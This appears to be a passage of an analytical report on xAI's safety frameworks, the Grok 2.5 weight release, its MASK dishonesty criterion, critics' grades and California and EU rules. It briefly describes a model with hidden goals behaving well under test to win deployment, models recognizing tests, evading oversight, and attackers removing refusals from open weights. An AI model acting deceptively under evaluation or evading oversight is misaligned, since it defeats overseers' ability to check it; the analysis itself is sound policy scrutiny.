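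xAI could object that the RMF allows it to run the test with an honesty instruction in the system prompt, as it did for Grok 4. This would probably not have been enough. Grok 2 would need an improvement of more than 13 points, and the similar instruction that Ren and colleagues tried on two Llama 2 models achieved less than that on both. In any case a downloaded copy does not come with the instruction.

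The paper also describes a remedy that xAI could have built into the weights it released. The researchers used representation engineering, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity, to train the two Llama models to be more honest. Their scores rose by 6.6 and 13.1 points. If the larger gain carried over to a far bigger model, it would have brought Grok 2 just under the limit. Nothing in xAI's release suggests that it tried anything similar.

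The 63% figure is more useful for judging whether xAI follows its own rule than for measuring danger, because xAI chose the MASK test and set the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

### Whether publishing weights is "system deployment"

xAI made both criteria conditions for "system deployment" and did not define the term. Whether they applied to Grok 2.5 depends on what it means.

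On a narrow reading, xAI deploys a system when it runs a model for users. The word "system" supports this reading, since it suggests the model together with its prompt and filters. The opening of the RMF also lists "development, deployment, and release" as if they were separate activities. Much of the document is written for a model that xAI runs as a service. Filters apply when someone queries the model, and the section on deployment decisions starts with the features that app users and business customers receive. xAI had also been using Grok 2.5 since 2024, so it could say that it deployed the model long before the RMF existed and only published the weights of an old product in August 2025.

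A broader reading counts publishing a model's weights as deployment. In the section on deployment decisions, xAI considers cases in which, for some "type of release", the benefits of "model deployment" may outweigh the risks. That wording makes sense only if a release is a kind of deployment. The RMF's stated aim is to reduce the risk that people use xAI's models to cause serious harm, which they can do with a downloaded model as well as a hosted one. Grok 2.5's age is also a weak reason to exempt it. The February draft applied only to future models, but xAI later removed that limit, which suggests that it wanted the final version to cover its existing models.

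The broader reading fits the text better, though the wording of the criteria leaves real room for doubt. If it is correct, xAI probably broke its own MASK criterion three days after publishing it. The company might answer that it relied on the exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks, but it published no assessment of those benefits and risks for Grok 2.5. If the narrow reading is correct, xAI broke no rule, because the RMF then contains no numerical condition for publishing weights. That would be a strange gap, since xAI promised in the document's first lines to cover release and was about to publish a model.

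### The promise to open Grok 3

In his post of 23 August, Musk also wrote that xAI would make Grok 3 open source "in about 6 months", which would be around late February 2026. Several outlets treated this as a firm plan. In *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang presented the two models together as xAI's entry into a contest with Chinese developers, whose models Beebom ranked highest among open releases.

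Musk renewed the promise in early February 2026, less than a week after he announced SpaceX's purchase of xAI. TechBriefly reported that he replied "Yes" when asked on X whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available. His reply only repeated the August pledge and gave no new date, although TechBriefly wrote that it fulfilled the pledge.

As of August 2026, about six months after the date Musk had first suggested, xAI was not known to have released Grok 3's weights. It did release other code. In January it published the recommendation algorithm that selects posts for X users, and in July it published Grok Build, a tool that lets programmers use Grok from the command line, under the Apache 2.0 license. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, counted 844,530 lines of code and suggested that xAI was trying to regain trust after users discovered that the tool could upload entire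 folders of their files to the company's storage. The release includes the tool's system prompts but not a model, so anyone who wants to run Grok Build without xAI's servers has to supply one.

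## Critics' assessments, replies and the later versions of the framework

The most detailed criticism of the August RMF came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the AI Lab Watch blog. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, written about two weeks after the RMF appeared, he argued that the document does very little to reduce risk. His main objection is that MASK cannot detect a model that has its own goals but behaves well so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model could get a perfect score. xAI conceded part of this in the FAIF, where it wrote that a model may change its behavior if it can recognize a test.

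Stein-Perlman also found it implausible that xAI's security could keep criminals from stealing its models. He wrote that even Google does not claim that much, and that xAI could have let an auditor comment or published the results of simulated attacks. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally exposed hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. A week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Neither incident involved model weights, so both are indirect evidence. But criminals can bribe or threaten an employee, and a company that cannot stop one engineer from leaving with its code is probably vulnerable to that too.

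The post also preserves a paragraph that xAI deleted from the Grok 4 model card. In it, xAI reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. The finding is relevant to any future release of Grok 4's weights but does not apply to Grok 2.5.

### Misuse through a service and misuse through weights

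Stein-Perlman separates misuse through a service from misuse through weights, and considers the first a relatively small problem. One of his reasons is that companies could stop offering their models widely if such misuse became serious. That reason does not apply to published weights, which a company cannot withdraw. Another reason is that a service only has to avoid giving more help than people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. Each capable open-weight release therefore makes that standard easier for other companies' services to meet.

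The post cites Grok 2's MASK score but does not discuss the release of the Grok 2.5 weights, which were already public. When Stein-Perlman reposted it a week later, xAI had not replied and he had heard no disagreement from anyone else.

### Grok Code Fast 1

In the week after it issued the RMF, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. Its model card gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, well over the RMF's limit of 50%. xAI did not acknowledge that the model had failed the criterion, but said it considered the release safe because the model had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4 and few people were likely to use it as a general-purpose assistant.

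The criterion has no exception for weak or specialized models. The second reason is also odd for a test meant to address loss of control, since a coding agent takes actions on a computer, often with less supervision than a chatbot. This case is clearer than Grok 2.5's because xAI clearly deployed the model by offering it as a service, while a breach in Grok 2.5's case depends on whether publishing weights counts as deployment. The case also suggests that xAI would have released Grok 2.5 even if it had applied the criterion and seen the model fail.

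### What the graders measured

Several organizations have compared xAI's safety work with that of other companies. The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices as a whole. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored only the documents that companies published after the Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the same kind of documents without grading them.

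| Assessor | Method | xAI's result | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts grade nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators | F overall (0.65 on a scale to 4.3), D for its safety framework | Lists Grok-1 but not Grok 2.5 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Researchers score 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries | 16% (median 18%, best 34%) | Does not assess releases |
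| METR | Staff record which of nine common elements each of 12 frameworks contains | Six of nine | No element covers deliberate publication |

xAI had done better in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), with a D overall (1.17) and a D+ for its framework. It has since dropped from fourth place to seventh. The F is not a verdict on open weights. In the area of current harms, where xAI also got an F, reviewers pointed to the mass production of sexualized images, some of them of children, by the Grok service in early 2026. On the framework, they credited xAI with some useful threat modeling but found no defined decision-maker or oversight body, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The evidence given to them described the August 2025 RMF, although xAI had replaced it five months before the evidence closed on 3 June 2026. The D is therefore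 a grade for an outdated document.

One of the index's indicators measures whether a model's safeguards can survive further training. The entry for xAI describes the company's frontier weights as protected and notes that Grok-1 came without tamper-resistant safeguards. Grok 2.5 would have been the better example, because Grok-1 had no refusal training for such safeguards to protect.

The index also reproduces results from the Center for AI Safety that bear on xAI's two criteria. In May 2026 Grok 4.3 had a MASK score of 48.3%, less than two points under xAI's limit, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 9.9%. Grok 4.3 apparently failed to refuse 43.9% of a set of hazardous virology questions. This was one of the better results among eight models, but far above the 5% that xAI allows on its own restricted questions. The two sets of questions differ, so the result does not prove that Grok 4.3 would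 fail xAI's test.

In October 2024, before xAI had any framework, TIME reported that SaferAI had rated it last of six companies, with 0 out of 5. In the later study, xAI scored 31% for risk modeling, which means describing how harm might come about, and ranked second only to Meta. It scored 5% for risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards against misuse and evidence that they work. That was the lowest score of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for what a company says it "may" do than for what it says it "will" do, and the RMF often says "may". They scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it.

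The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July table of scores that uses SaferAI's categories, gives xAI 31% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 21%. Google DeepMind's score fell by the same amount, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta fell too. Stricter scoring would explain much of this, so the lower score is not proof that xAI's framework got worse between the draft and the August version.

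METR found no conditions in xAI's framework for halting development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and no schedule for evaluations. It credited xAI with capability thresholds, citing the RMF's introduction, which mentions thresholds that xAI "may utilize". That credit is generous, since xAI had removed the draft's thresholds for biology and hacking scores by August. METR's element on weight security concerns access by unauthorized people, so it does not apply to weights that a company publishes itself.

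None of these assessments tests the RMF against the Grok 2.5 release, so their general criticisms are not findings about that release. The index does show that a framework can address open-weight releases. It quotes Meta's 2026 framework, which requires safeguards to withstand realistic attacks. For open-weight releases, those attacks include further training of the model. xAI's framework has no equivalent requirement.

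### The case for releasing Grok 2.5

There is a good argument that releasing Grok 2.5 was harmless. By August 2025 the model was about a year old, and people could already download stronger ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release advanced open-weight models, says that such models match the capabilities of closed ones within a few months. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have had little reason to choose Grok 2.5, which was weaker and needed eight expensive processors.

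Later evidence strengthens the argument. In the Center for AI Safety's virology results, the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 refused none of the hazardous questions, and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 refused fewer than 2%. Because these models are newer than Grok 2.5 and rarely refuse, an attacker would gain little by removing Grok 2.5's refusals.

Publishing the weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can measure how Grok 2.5 behaves without a system prompt. Publication also spreads power, because users do not depend on a company that could change the model, raise its price or cut them off. For those who fear that a handful of firms will control advanced AI, this is a safety argument for publishing weights.

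The argument is probably right about how much risk Grok 2.5 added. But a company has to measure marginal risk, and xAI published no measurement. xAI would need to compare Grok 2.5, with its refusals removed, against the best open-weight models in biology, chemistry and hacking, because a model that is weaker on average can still be better at one dangerous task. *Beyond the Binary* treats the rapid progress of open models as a reason for more assessment, and proposes that companies release models in tiers according to "demonstrated safety and contextual risk".

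Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies keep measuring risk relative to competitors, they could together weaken standards over time. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no company assessed.

The argument gets weaker as xAI publishes models closer to the frontier. It depends on how capable the model is compared with the best open-weight alternatives, not on its age. xAI's delay in releasing Grok 3 has therefore made that release easier to defend. Releasing Grok 4 would be harder to defend, given the UK institute's finding about the version without safeguards, unless xAI could show that equally capable models were already public.

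OpenAI carried out an assessment of this kind before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. For biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it on security challenges in a coding environment. The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

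### The December 2025 framework and California law

xAI replaced the RMF with the FAIF on 30 December 2025, two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect. xAI states that the FAIF complies with the law and adopts its definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The RMF had used more than one hundred deaths.

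The new version answers some of the criticism. xAI now names security measures, including encryption of model weights, access limits and real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers. Before deployment, it reviews benchmark results and how well its safeguards work. It also reviews dangers, such as a model evading oversight, before it uses the model extensively inside the company, a subject that Stein-Perlman had found missing. But xAI kept both numerical criteria unchanged, including the MASK limit that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed. It also kept the exception for a "type of release" whose benefits outweigh the risks, and the framework still does not mention open weights.

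xAI's framework does not define deployment, but SB 53 does. Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights allows all of these. The law excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but that exclusion would not cover a public download under a general license.

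The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took several times that amount and training Grok 2 took less than half of it. By those estimates, Grok 3 is a frontier model and Grok 2.5 is not. xAI also released Grok 2.5 before the law took effect. The threshold is fixed, so Grok 3 does not lose this status as better models appear.

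If xAI published Grok 3's weights, it would therefore be deploying a frontier model. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with affiliated companies, have revenue above $500 million, and SpaceX's revenue puts xAI well over this threshold. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

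SB 53's reporting rules may not cover the release of Grok 3's weights. The law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. xAI has offered Grok 3 as a service since February 2025, so it could argue that releasing the weights does not make the model new. xAI would still have to follow its framework, but a violation would be hard to prove because the framework does not explain how to judge an open-weight release.

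### The June 2026 framework and the EU Code

The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 follows the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act. xAI now covers four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It no longer treats nuclear risk as acceptable in advance, and for hacking it adds refusal training, filters and monitoring to the basic refusal policy. Its security plans now also cover threats from insiders and state-sponsored attackers. xAI cites outside evaluations of its controls but does not give the results.

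The framework no longer includes its two numerical criteria or its list of named benchmarks. Instead, xAI says it will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, using a safety margin and risk tiers that it does not publish. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Dropping the MASK limit meets Stein-Perlman's objection that it was nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. xAI may have given regulators more detail, but the public has less to check and can no longer catch the kind of failure that Grok Code Fast 1's score revealed.

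The June version is still an improvement for published weights. xAI says its safeguards take into account a model's "release and distribution strategy", which should require it to consider that a downloaded model runs without xAI's filters. The framework now requires risk to be acceptable before a model is released for public use, and it no longer makes an exception for releases with large benefits. xAI also lists ways of finding problems that do not depend on its own servers, such as monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums, and taking reports from people who modify its models. These could detect some misuse of a downloaded copy, but only after release.

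The Code's wording also fits open release. The June framework applies to making a model available on the market, and the EU AI Act's recitals name direct download as one way of doing so. The Code also contains a form of the marginal-risk argument. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the Code, exempts a model from the duty to protect unreleased weights if it is less capable than some open-weight model already on the market, presumably because a thief would gain little that is not already free. This exemption concerns only theft, so a company that wants to publish a model still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. xAI has not said how it would decide this for a model it can no longer monitor or withdraw.
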